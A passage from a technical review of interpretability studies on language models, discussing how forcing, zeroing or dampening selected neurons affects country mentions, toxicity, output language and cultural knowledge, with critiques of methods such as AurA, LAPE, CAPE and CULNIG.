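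The paper's data could answer part of this question without any new generation. It includes text generated after the prompt "In Colombia," with the units of each of 67 countries forced on. If Argentina's units have an effect specific to Argentina, Argentine people and places should appear more often when those units are forced on than when Norway's or Kenya's are. Averaging this difference over all countries would give a decent estimate of how specific the effect is, but the paper doesn't include it.

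It is also unclear how strong the forcing was. Faisal and Anastasopoulos selected 10 or 50 units in every layer, but they don't say how many they forced during generation. Even 10 in each of GPT2-medium's 24 blocks would make 240 units, or 0.11% of those searched, which is more than twice the share at which the bird story broke down. Several samples in the appendix barely make sense, including an English one about "regular royalties on a $27,800 per fee". BLOOM-560m is small and might write badly anyway, but excessive forcing would have the same effect.

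The most visible effect was on language. About 5.85% of BLOOM's sentences were in a different language from the prompt, and for some pairings the share was above half. The appendix lists 20 continuations of the English prompt "In Colombia," with the units for Argentina forced, and 15 of them are in Spanish. One discusses the Argentine politician Cristina Kirchner and another mentions Argentina's borders, but most have nothing clearly Argentine besides the language. The sentences used to select the units were in English, so the Spanish must come from associations the model already had.

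Without a baseline, it is unclear whether the forced units caused the switch to Spanish. "Colombia" is spelled the same in both languages, so a small multilingual model might switch to Spanish after that word even if no units were forced. Results for other pairings are mixed. French prompts about Vietnam with Austria's units forced mostly led to Vietnamese, which fits the prompt's country. Chinese prompts about New Zealand with Uganda's units forced mostly led to Korean, which fits neither country. The language detector may have misidentified some outputs, since it has trouble with short, garbled sentences.

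### Setting the units to zero

Suau and colleagues tried setting expert units to zero and found that it was "not an effective approach to remove a concept". They concluded that expert units are useful for inducing a concept but not for removing it. They report this in the discussion of limitations, but give no data for it in the main text or the appendices. They also don't say which concepts they tried, how many units they zeroed or how they judged the result.

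The "ablation" in Faisal and Anastasopoulos's paper consists of using masked and incoherent versions of their news sentences. They did not zero any country units, or remove anything else from the model while it generated text.

The first measurements of zeroing came two years later and concerned toxic language. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) selected units much as before, using 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. They ranked the units by AUROC instead of AP, and found that both rankings gave similar results. They then had each model generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 5,000 prompts, and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. This does test free text, although the texts are short.

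For each model, they zeroed the number of units that worked best while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by less than 2. The toxicity score fell by only 2% to 13% on five models (GPT2-XL and two sizes each of Falcon and MPT), but by 65% on Llama-2-7B and 73% on Mistral-7B.

So the 2022 finding holds for GPT-2 and similar models but not for all models. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues point out that Mistral and Llama-2 use gated MLP blocks, and leave open whether this explains the difference. If it does, zeroing country units might work better in most current models, which are also gated, than the GPT-2 results suggest. But two models are too few to show that gating is the cause, since they also differ from the others in their training data.

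### Why forcing can work where zeroing fails

Forcing units on can change the text more than zeroing them. Suppose a unit contributes 0.3 to the score of the token "Galway" at a point where the model might write it. Zeroing the unit removes at most this 0.3. Forcing can raise the contribution to the unit's peak at every token, and more units can be added until the text changes. Once the story mentions Galway, other Irish words also become more likely, which adds to the effect of forcing. This feedback helps zeroing less, because if a single Irish word gets through or the prompt already contains one, attention can carry the information forward without the zeroed units.

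In many texts, the unit's value may also be close to zero already. A unit that responds to Ireland and little else is near zero during a wedding story with no Irish content, so setting it to zero changes little. It would become active only after the story had turned to Ireland, when it might be too late to prevent the turn. Suau and colleagues don't report what values their units take on ordinary text, so this explanation is a guess. It also can't explain a failure to remove Ireland from a text that is already about Ireland, where the units should be active.

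Redundancy probably matters more. The search often finds several excellent detectors for the same concept, and the pronoun test found useful units well below the top 30. Zeroing the best 30 leaves the rest in place, and later layers may be able to read the concept from any of them. This would also explain why forcing works with so few units, since a few may be enough to introduce a concept even though removing it requires zeroing most of the units that carry it.

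Besides having spare routes, models can react to the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). In each run they replaced the output of one layer, either an attention module or an MLP, with that layer's output on a different prompt, which removed the layer's information about the player.

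They measured the layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the most probable token, with everything after it held constant. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is replaced and all later layers can change in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also remove information that later layers use.

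Later layers restored part of the lost score in two ways. In some cases, a later attention layer increased its own contribution. When McGrath and colleagues replaced attention layer 18 in one example, layer 20 made up for part of the loss. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less because its lead had shrunk. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

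The effect on an answer can be large. Suppose the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.9, and one layer contributes 2.0 to its score. Scores enter the probability through an exponential, so losing all 2.0 would divide the odds of 9 to 1 by $e^{2.0}$:

$$\frac{9}{e^{2.0}} = 1.22 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.55 \qquad\qquad \frac{9}{e^{0.6}} = 4.94 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.83$$

With 70% of the loss restored, only 0.6 is missing, so the probability falls to 0.83 instead of 0.55. Someone looking only at the answer would conclude that the layer hardly matters.

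McGrath and colleagues' model compensated for ablated parts even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout had been an earlier guess at why models learn to compensate. The researchers speculate that training itself sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would favor networks that still work when parts fail, but they didn't test this.

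It is uncertain how much of this carries over to country units. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, and removing 30 neurons may be too small a change to trigger compensation. They also studied single factual answers, not stories. Still, if the model does compensate in this way, zeroing Irish units could leave a text just as Irish even if the model normally uses those units.

Another possibility is that the units detect a concept without writing anything useful to the residual stream. This can't be the whole explanation for the bird units, since forcing them on did make birds appear in the text. It is more plausible for the country units, because Faisal and Anastasopoulos have not shown that forcing them on changes which countries the text mentions.

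### Turning units down instead of off

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues wanted to change many more units without breaking the model. In MPT-7B, zeroing a small number of toxicity units reduced toxicity slightly, but zeroing more than about 2,000 raised both toxicity and perplexity. They suspected that zeroing so many units disrupts the computation, so they tried dampening them all by the same factor instead. When they halved the activations, they could change around 4,000 units with little effect on perplexity. With the best settings, toxicity fell by a factor of 2.3 and perplexity rose by 0.92. Dampening random units raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, so the reduction was not merely a side effect of damaging the model.

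Constant dampening requires a search for the right number of units and the right factor in each model. Their final method, AurA, avoids this by giving each unit its own factor:

$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_m - 0.5)$$

AurA scales down every unit with an AUROC above the chance level of 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. A unit with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its activation, and one with 0.9 keeps 20%. The strongest toxicity detectors in the models examined kept roughly 20% to 30%, so AurA did not fully silence any unit. Zeroing the same set of units in MPT-7B pushed perplexity above 1,000.

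The intervention only scales the output of a linear map, so one can build it into the model by scaling the corresponding weights, and the model will run as fast as before.

| Model | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: best zeroing | Toxicity: AurA | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: best zeroing | Perplexity: AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
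| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.78 | 5.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

AurA reduced toxicity by 24% to 54%, and human raters also found its continuations about half as toxic on average. It was more consistent than zeroing, but zeroing did better on the two gated models. In Llama-2, however, zeroing lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 49.0% to 31.8%, while AurA lowered it to 46.4%. AurA also lowered Falcon-7B's accuracy on the same questions from 38.2% to 22.7%. Part of that drop came from correct answers in full sentences, which were scored as wrong because the scoring requires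 an exact match. Accepting longer answers that contain the original answer reduced the loss from 15.5 points to about 9.

These results fit the redundancy explanation fairly well. Slightly changing thousands of units had a larger effect than removing a smaller number, at least in the five models without gating. The results also show that units selected as detectors can affect what a model ordinarily writes, which forcing units on could not establish by itself.

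Suau, Delobelle and colleagues tested only toxicity, though they expect similar behaviour for any concept that a set of sentences can define. Countries differ from toxicity in ways that could matter. A sentence can almost always continue without toxicity, but a story needs a setting, so suppressing Ireland may just move the story to Scotland. The concept of a country also includes facts about it, and the TriviaQA results suggest that broad dampening can impair recall of facts unrelated to the target.

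The labelled sentences also limit what AurA can suppress. When Suau, Delobelle and colleagues instructed a version of Falcon-7B to be toxic, AurA roughly halved the toxicity on average but failed against some instructions to be "unethical" and "foolish". They suggest that the Wikipedia comments don't cover these ideas. Similarly, suppressing Irish units selected on business news might not stop a model from writing about pubs and hurling.

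Country datasets would need to be larger, too. AurA dampens every unit whose AUROC is above 0.5, even by chance. With 500 positive and 2,000 negative sentences, an irrelevant unit's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a typical irrelevant unit that lands above 0.5 keeps 97% of its activation. With datasets the size of Faisal and Anastasopoulos's, such a unit keeps 93%, or about 81% if the positives are ten sentences repeated ten times. Up to half of the irrelevant units could be affected, and the combined damage might be much larger than any effect on Ireland.

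### Masking only part of a unit's range

Dampening a polysemantic neuron weakens its response to every concept that activates it, so dampening one to suppress Ireland may also affect texts about Britain. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose changing the neuron's activation only when it falls in the range typical of the target concept.

For each neuron, they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its activation on examples of the concept. They then set the activation to zero if it is within $2.5\sigma$ of $\mu$, and leave it alone otherwise. For example, if a neuron's activation is usually between 2 and 4 on Irish sentences and between 0 and 1 on British ones, this removes its contribution to the Irish sentences but not to the British ones.

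The method depends on different concepts having different ranges of activation in a neuron. Haider and colleagues found that a neuron's activations on one concept roughly follow a bell curve. They describe the overlap between concepts as limited, but in Llama-3.2-3B, on a dataset of short texts labelled by emotion, they found an overlap of more than 75% in about 42% of the comparisons between pairs of concepts. When the curves overlap that much, masking the range for one concept also removes most of the values for the other.

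The researchers tested the method by having Llama classify texts after seeing a few worked examples, while they masked 30% of the residual stream coordinates in its second-to-last layer. AP searches usually rank MLP neurons or other units instead. For AG News, which sorts news into world affairs, sport, business and science, they used only texts that Llama had classified correctly. Accuracy on the target category fell to about 7% whether they masked whole coordinates or only the target's range of values. Accuracy on the other categories fell to 34% with whole-coordinate masking and 52% with range masking. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with whole-coordinate masking and to 8.0 with range masking.

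Range masking was therefore clearly more selective, but the other categories still lost almost half of their accuracy. A gentler variant, which suppresses activations completely at the centre of the range but keeps up to half of their original value towards the edges, did better. When it was applied to one category of DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries, accuracy on the other categories fell by 22 points. Replacing activations with the neuron's average lowered it by 55 points when limited to the target's range, and by 69 when applied to all values.

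The overlap problem could be worse for countries than for news categories, because neighbouring countries tend to share top units and may produce similar values in them. Range masking would help with Ireland and Britain only if the shared units respond to the two at different strengths. It also doesn't prevent later layers from compensating, so a model may be able to replace a missing Irish signal however precisely it is removed. Haider and colleagues measured accuracy at naming a category, which takes a single word, so we can't tell from their figures whether a masked model would set fewer stories in Ireland.

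## Can units for a country's culture be told apart from units for its language?

Much of the world's text about Iran is in Persian. If a search finds neurons that are active on texts about Iran and inactive on texts about Germany or China, some of them may be responding to the Persian language. Such neurons would respond just as much to a Persian chemistry textbook, and zeroing them would damage the model's Persian without removing anything it has learned about Iran.

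Faisal and Anastasopoulos avoided this problem when selecting their country units because the positive and negative sentences in each dataset were in the same language. The problem arises when a search compares cultures using texts in different languages. The table shows how often three imaginary neurons are active on four kinds of text.

| Text | Persian-language neuron | Iran neuron | Neuron that needs both |
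|---|---|---|---|
| Persian, about Iran | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Persian, about the United States | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| English, about Iran | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| English, about the United States | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A researcher who has only Persian texts about Iran and English texts about the United States sees only the top and bottom rows, where the three neurons look identical. Namazifard and Galke tried to separate culture neurons from language neurons by finding the language neurons first and excluding them.

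### Scoring how language-specific a neuron is

Their starting point was a score that Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, had introduced under the name language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through a model and counted how often each neuron was active, meaning that its value was above zero. (In gated models they looked only at the gate, the Swish factor.) For neuron $j$ and language $k$, this gives an activation probability $p_j^k$. Dividing by the sum over all languages turns these into shares, and LAPE is the entropy of the shares:

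$$p_j'^{\,k} = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_{k'} p_j^{k'}}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k p_j'^{\,k} \log p_j'^{\,k}$$

Suppose there are six languages, and a neuron is active on 30% of Persian tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other five. The probabilities add up to 0.40, so the shares are 0.75 for Persian and 0.05 for each other language. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

$$-0.75 \ln 0.75 - 5 \times 0.05 \ln 0.05 = 0.96$$

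A neuron that is equally active in all six languages has an entropy of $\ln 6 = 1.79$, the highest possible value. Low entropy means that a neuron is active mainly in a few languages. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

A language-specific neuron can be specific to more than one language. If a neuron were active on 30% of tokens in two languages and 2% in the other four, its entropy would be 1.14, which might still be low enough for it to be selected. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that such a neuron counts as specific to both languages. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of their Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, perhaps because the two languages share characters.

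Entropy also doesn't measure how active a neuron is overall. A neuron with activation probabilities of 0.0030 and 0.0002 would have the same entropy, 0.96, as the one above, although it is almost never active. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues kept only those whose activation probability in at least one language was above the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In Llama-2-70B this threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language.

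A neuron that responds only to the word "Galway" can have a high average precision, but it would never meet Tang and colleagues' minimum, because no ordinary text consists mostly of that word. The minimum makes sense for languages, because every token of a Persian text is Persian, but it suits countries less well.

### Subtracting language from culture

Namazifard and Galke applied the same formula to cultures and called the result culture activation probability entropy (CAPE). They needed text rich in cultural material, so they assembled MUREL, a collection of 69 existing datasets with 85.2 million tokens. It covers six cultures, which they chose by language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. German has the most tokens (19.9 million) and Persian the fewest (10.8 million).

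MUREL defines culture broadly. It includes proverbs, idioms, poetry, fairy tales and moral norms, but also dialects, politeness, slang and texts labelled by their authors' demographics. Some of the material comes from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Namazifard and Galke turned its questions into statements such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" (family is important in my life), which has nothing German about it except the language.

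They computed LAPE on Wikipedia, with 100 million tokens per language, and CAPE on MUREL, with 10 million tokens per culture. In each case they kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They then removed from each culture's neurons those that were also specific to its language:

$$\text{pure culture neurons} = \text{culture neurons} \setminus \text{language neurons}$$

They did this in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The number of neurons selected ranged from 1,004 in Qwen to 7,373 in Gemma. Qwen's number is low because the paper counts only 3,584 neurons in each of Qwen's 28 layers, which is the width of the model's residual stream. Each MLP block actually has 18,944 neurons, so the search may have missed most of them.

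On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure, while the other 43.3% were also language neurons. Namazifard and Galke take the pure neurons as evidence that models store much of their cultural information separately from language. But if the two searches were unrelated, the overlap would be at most about 1%, since each selects only 1% of all neurons. CAPE on MUREL therefore finds many of the same neurons as LAPE on Wikipedia, as one would expect if both searches respond largely to language.

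They also found no neuron that was pure for all six cultures, and concluded that cultural representations are highly specific. The selection method makes this result almost inevitable, because a neuron that is about equally active on all six cultures has an entropy close to the maximum of 1.79, so it can't be among the 1% of neurons selected for having the lowest entropy.

### What the subtraction can leave behind

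Subtraction removes only neurons that pass the cutoff on Wikipedia. A neuron just inside the lowest 1% on MUREL but just outside it on Wikipedia counts as pure, even if it is almost equally language-specific on both.

Differences in style are a bigger problem. Persian Wikipedia consists of formal encyclopedia articles, while MUREL has proverbs, survey answers and conversations. A neuron that responds to informal Persian would be active on MUREL and mostly inactive on Wikipedia, so the subtraction would not remove it. The same is true of a neuron that responds to German dialect spellings. MUREL treats dialect as part of culture, but that makes the idea of "culture independent of language" unclear.

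Subtraction can also discard the culture neurons it is meant to find. Persian Wikipedia has many articles about Iranian cities, rulers and food, so a neuron that responds to Iran in any language may also look specific to Persian and be removed.

LAPE neurons may not even represent a language as such. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, ran the LAPE search on the same sentences in their native script and in Latin letters. In Llama-3.2-1B, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of neurons was usually below 0.3, and the overlap between the sets for romanised text and English was close to zero. For Hindi, even removing the accents from the romanised text produced a largely different set. The sets also stayed separate in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which understood romanised text better.

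Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between the units found for the original and shuffled sentences was often above 0.7. Verma and colleagues conclude that these units mostly track the surface form of text. Subtracting the units for Persian in its usual script would therefore leave many units for Persian in Latin letters. If the cultural texts contained more Persian in Latin letters, those units might be mistaken for cultural ones.

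It's also unclear how a neuron could meet Tang and colleagues' minimum by responding to culture. Namazifard and Galke don't say whether CAPE uses the same minimum, though they otherwise follow the earlier method closely. If it does, each culture neuron is active on a large share of the tokens in one culture's texts. Such a neuron could be responding to a topic that continues through a passage, but it could also be responding to language, script or style, which are present throughout every passage.

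### What zeroing does to perplexity

Namazifard and Galke zeroed each culture's neurons and measured perplexity on held-out parts of MUREL, using 100,000 tokens per culture. In all four models, perplexity rose mainly on the culture whose neurons they had zeroed and changed little on the others. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had very little effect.

In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing all of a culture's neurons had the largest effect. Zeroing only the pure culture neurons, those left after the subtraction, had about 76.3% of that effect, which was more than zeroing the language neurons had. This is the best evidence in the paper that the subtraction leaves something important, because if the pure neurons were just weaker language neurons, one might expect the language neurons to matter more.

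But Namazifard and Galke selected the culture neurons on MUREL and the language neurons on Wikipedia, and tested both on MUREL. This test would favor neurons that respond to the style of proverbs and survey answers, even if they carry no cultural knowledge. The paper has no results for ordinary text in the same language. If zeroing the pure Persian neurons raised perplexity just as much on a Persian article about chemistry, they would not be culture neurons in a useful sense. They could also be tested on English text about Iran, where zeroing them should raise perplexity if they encode Iranian culture.

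Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so it doesn't show which ones were affected. Suppose zeroing the units raises it from 10 to 11. The probability of every token could have fallen by about 9%, which would suggest that the model had become slightly worse at Persian in general. The same rise would occur if one token in twenty lost 85% of its probability and the rest stayed the same, which would suggest that the model had lost information about some names and customs. Reporting perplexity separately for names, cultural terms and ordinary words would help distinguish these cases.

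Most importantly, perplexity on existing text does not measure what a model would write. After the ablation, the model might still set a story in Tehran and describe the new year's table correctly, or it might switch to English. Namazifard and Galke list their reliance on perplexity as a limitation and call for behavioural tests. They also made their claims slightly more cautious. In the first version's abstract, they described culture neurons as adjustable independently of language neurons, but in the published abstract they wrote "largely independently". A later attempt to reproduce CAPE, which the next section covers, failed.

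### Language neurons change what the model writes

For language neurons, there is much more evidence from generated text. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues adapted the expert-unit method to six languages in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024). They averaged each neuron's activations over a text instead of taking the maximum, since a language should affect every token. They then selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, and set each of the 2,000 to its median value for the target language.

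With no prompt, XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, wrote in the target language 9.3% of the time on average. Forcing raised this to 88.3%. It raised the rate from 12.3% to 92.7% in BLOOM-1.7B, but only from 14.5% to 35.7% in Llama-2-7B, whose training data was about 90% English.

The neurons with the lowest average precision were essential in some cases. When Kojima and colleagues forced only the top 1,000 neurons for Chinese in BLOOM, the share of Chinese text fell from 6% to 1%. Forcing only the bottom 1,000 raised it to 89%. A search for country units that keeps only the best detectors could miss neurons of this kind, which would be less active when the country comes up.

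Zeroing language neurons also affects free text, whereas Suau and colleagues' attempts to remove a concept from GPT-2 did not. Tang and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. They also raised each language's neurons to their average activation in that language and measured how often the model replied in the language of the question.

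| Language | Quality: unchanged | Quality: random neurons zeroed | Quality: own neurons zeroed | Right language: unchanged | Right language: neurons raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 87% | 99% |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 73% | 90% |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 81% | 93% |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 60% | 97% |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 40% | 99% |
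| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 79% | 100% |

The damage spread to related languages: zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the score for French to 2.57, almost as much as zeroing the French neurons did. In one example, the prompt was a request in Simplified Chinese to describe standing on the summit of Everest. With the Simplified Chinese neurons zeroed, the model answered in Traditional characters with English mixed in, but it still described a proud climber on the summit. This change in script but not in subject fits Verma and colleagues' later findings.

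Language may be easier to remove than a country because a model has to produce each token in some language. Its language neurons are therefore active throughout, and zeroing them always removes some activation. An Ireland unit may be close to zero for most of a story, so zeroing it there would change little.

### Forcing a language can change the country

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) extended these experiments to 21 languages in *Language Arithmetics*. In one test, they asked Llama-3.1-8B in Russian where it was from while suppressing its Russian neurons and boosting its German ones. The model's output was "Ich komme aus Deutschland" (I come from Germany). Kojima and colleagues got a similar result with XGLM-564M. When they forced its Spanish neurons to activate, the model produced a list of South American countries.

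A model that has started a sentence in German doesn't need a Germany unit to say that the speaker comes from Germany, because that is the likeliest continuation. Someone who counted only the countries in the output would therefore conclude too quickly that these were Germany units or South America units. The same problem complicates any experiment that measures country content in multilingual models, including the one in which forcing Argentina's units coincided with a lot of Spanish text. A simple precaution is to check first whether the language changed and to compare country content only among texts in the same language.

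Gurgurov and colleagues also zeroed the neurons for one major language after another while the model answered 70 English questions. Without its English neurons, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. When they zeroed the French neurons too, most of the answers that changed language were in Russian. Some answers stayed in English throughout. Suppressing the units for Ireland could similarly move a story to Scotland.

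### How reliable the control is

Control over the output language is far from complete. Using short questions and the top 5% of neurons, Gurgurov and colleagues switched Llama-3.1-8B's output to the target language in at most 55.4% of cases. They did this by adding the target language's average activation to each neuron's current value. Replacing the value instead worked in 42.8% of cases.

Results were better in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions in 32 languages by much of the same group. Its score combines how often answers are in the target language with how relevant they are. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, intervening on LAPE neurons scored 80.1 on average, compared with about 67 for asking for the language in the prompt. Adding a single direction to the residual stream scored slightly higher, at 84.5. This direction is the difference between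 the model's average states for two languages. The LAPE score was 85.1 for Persian but only 20.8 for Maltese and 7.6 for Tibetan.

Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested a more ordinary situation, in which a user tells a chat model which language to use and the model sometimes answers in another. Forcing Kojima and colleagues' neurons barely helped. Xie and colleagues report an average reduction in wrong-language answers of 0.83%, although the individual results in their paper average to about 2.5 percentage points, mostly from one model, BLOOMZ, on Japanese. Forcing sometimes increased wrong-language output, as in Chinese news summaries by the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, where it rose from 18% to 31%.

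Forcing usually raised the probability of tokens in the target language, but often not enough to make one of them the most probable. The model always output the most probable token in this experiment, so in those cases the text stayed in the wrong language.

When Xie and colleagues forced the Japanese neurons in Llama-3-8B, the answer changed language in 16% of cases, but its similarity in meaning to a reference answer changed noticeably in 37%. Some of that could be harmless rewording, but it suggests that these neurons contribute to content as well as language. Subtracting them from a set of culture neurons may therefore also remove neurons that affect content.

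Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) got a cleaner separation in *LangFIR* with sparse-autoencoder features. They collected the features that were active on every sample of text in a language, then discarded those that were also active on every sequence of random tokens. This removed nearly all of them and left fewer than five per language. Ablating the top two in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B made the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected its predictions in other languages. The exception was English, where ablating the features had almost no effect.

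A similar filter might improve the search for culture neurons if it used a different comparison text. Comparing against random tokens identifies features that respond to any text, but separating units for Iran from units for Persian would require comparing against Persian text about other places.

### Varying language and culture separately

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, built a dataset with all four combinations from the table at the start. For example, they asked at what age children start preschool in the United States and in China, each time in both English and Chinese. They did the same for five other languages, including Persian with Iran.

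Models often scored higher on questions about a culture when asked in that culture's language. Averaged over eight models, scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. But scores on questions about Iran were about one point lower in Persian than in English, partly because some of the models had been trained on little Persian.

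Ying and colleagues then looked at the most active neurons in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each question, they computed the share of neurons that were among the most active in, say, Chinese but not in English:

$$\frac{|N_{\text{Chinese}} \setminus N_{\text{English}}|}{|N_{\text{Chinese}}|}$$

If a model used separate neurons for language and culture, this share should be about the same whether the question is about China or the United States. In Llama, the share was higher for Chinese, Korean, Indonesian and Persian when language and culture matched, but not for Sundanese. In Qwen, it was higher for Chinese and Korean and lower for Persian and Sundanese. Spanish didn't fit the pattern.

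These results suggest that some neurons, like the third one in the table, respond to the combination of culture and language. A simpler possible explanation is that the model gives different answers in the two languages. If it answers a question about China correctly in Chinese but wrongly in English, the two answers would involve different neurons anyway. Comparing only questions that the model answers the same way in both languages would rule this out.

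If some neurons respond only to a combination of language and culture, no subtraction can sort them properly. For example, a neuron that responds to Iran only in Persian would end up in the "language" set or the "culture" set depending on how much of Persian Wikipedia is about Iran.

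## Does ablation remove knowledge of a country or only the response to its name?

If zeroing some neurons makes a model worse at questions about Iran, the model may have lost what it had learned about Iranian food and holidays. Or it may still have those facts but no longer respond to the word "Iran", and answer as if asked about another country. Yamamoto and colleagues built CULNIG (Culture Neuron Identification Pipeline with Gradient-based Scoring), a neuron search meant to distinguish these cases. It uses English questions for every country, which mostly avoids confusing culture with language, and selects neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answers rather than by how often they are active.

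### Estimating what a neuron adds to an answer

The search looks for neurons whose removal would lower the probability of the right answer. Let $P(u)$ be that probability when a neuron has activation $u$ and the input stays the same, and let $\bar u$ be the neuron's actual activation. Close to $\bar u$, a straight line approximates the curve:

$$P(u) \approx P(\bar u) + P'(\bar u)\,(u - \bar u)$$

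Setting $u = 0$ and rearranging gives the estimated loss from zeroing the neuron:

$$P(\bar u) - P(0) \approx \bar u\,P'(\bar u)$$

The score is the activation times the gradient. If the activation is 2.0 and the gradient is 0.03, the answer's probability is estimated to fall by 0.06, for example from 0.70 to 0.64. One forward and backward pass through the model gives the score for every neuron. Yamamoto and colleagues count about 1.1 million neurons in Google's gemma-3-12b-it, covering MLP gates and the query, key and value outputs in attention. The score can also find neurons that help when their activation is negative, which methods based on positive activation miss.

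The straight line can be far off when the model is already confident. Suppose there are two possible answers, the right one leads by 5 points of score, and one neuron supplies 4 of those points. The right answer has a probability of 0.993, which would fall to 0.731 without the neuron, a loss of 0.26. But the curve is almost flat at 0.993, so the estimated loss is only 0.03. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, use a costlier estimate that averages the gradient over $m$ evenly spaced activations between zero and the actual value:

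$$\bar u \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\,\bar u\right)$$

With enough steps, this approaches the true loss. CULNIG's score is the case $m = 1$.

Yamamoto and colleagues score each neuron at every token and keep the highest score. They then add up these maxima over all questions, giving more weight to those that the model answers confidently. Taking the maximum is an odd choice in theory, because zeroing a neuron removes it at every token, and the linear estimate of the effect is the sum of its token scores. They also tried the mean, which should rank neurons much as the sum does. Zeroing the neurons selected by the mean lowered gemma-3-12b-it's accuracy on the test questions only from 64.2% to 59.5%, while zeroing those selected by the maximum lowered it to 37.9%. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the signal because few tokens carry cultural content.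 The result also suggests that the score is better for finding influential neurons than for predicting the effect of zeroing them.

### Two controls for what is not knowledge

Yamamoto and colleagues computed the scores on multiple-choice questions from BLEnD about food, work and sport, and kept those about education, family and holidays for testing. One question is about a common snack for preschool children in the UK, with the options cookie, egg, fruit and jelly. The model answers with a letter, so a neuron can score well just by helping it produce letters. Chen and colleagues found such neurons in Llama-2-7B. These neurons recurred across unrelated questions and promoted option letters or words like "and". Excluding them made the remaining neurons more specific. Suppressing those selected for a question about a school subject then changed the answers to related questions 5.6 times as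 much as the answers to unrelated ones, up from 1.8 times.

CULNIG corrects for this by also scoring each neuron on a version of the prompt that keeps the instructions and the four options but omits the question. It subtracts that score from the neuron's score on the full prompt. When Yamamoto and colleagues skipped this step for gemma-3-12b-it, the search selected fewer neurons, and masking them had almost the same effect on BLEnD. But masking them lowered accuracy more on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, to 70.1% compared with 75.1% when the step was included.

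Deleting the question also deletes the country's name, so the subtraction does not remove neurons that respond only to the name. To find those neurons, Yamamoto and colleagues used CountryRC, their reading test in which the answer is always a country named in the passage. It has 50 problems for each country, half for selection and half for testing. They took the 1% of neurons that scored highest on this test and removed them from the selection.

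CULNIG therefore discards the neurons that track the country's name most strongly. That is sensible for studying knowledge, but someone who wants to stop a model from setting stories in Ireland may need to zero these same neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues don't mask them separately, so the effect of doing so on the model's answers is unknown.

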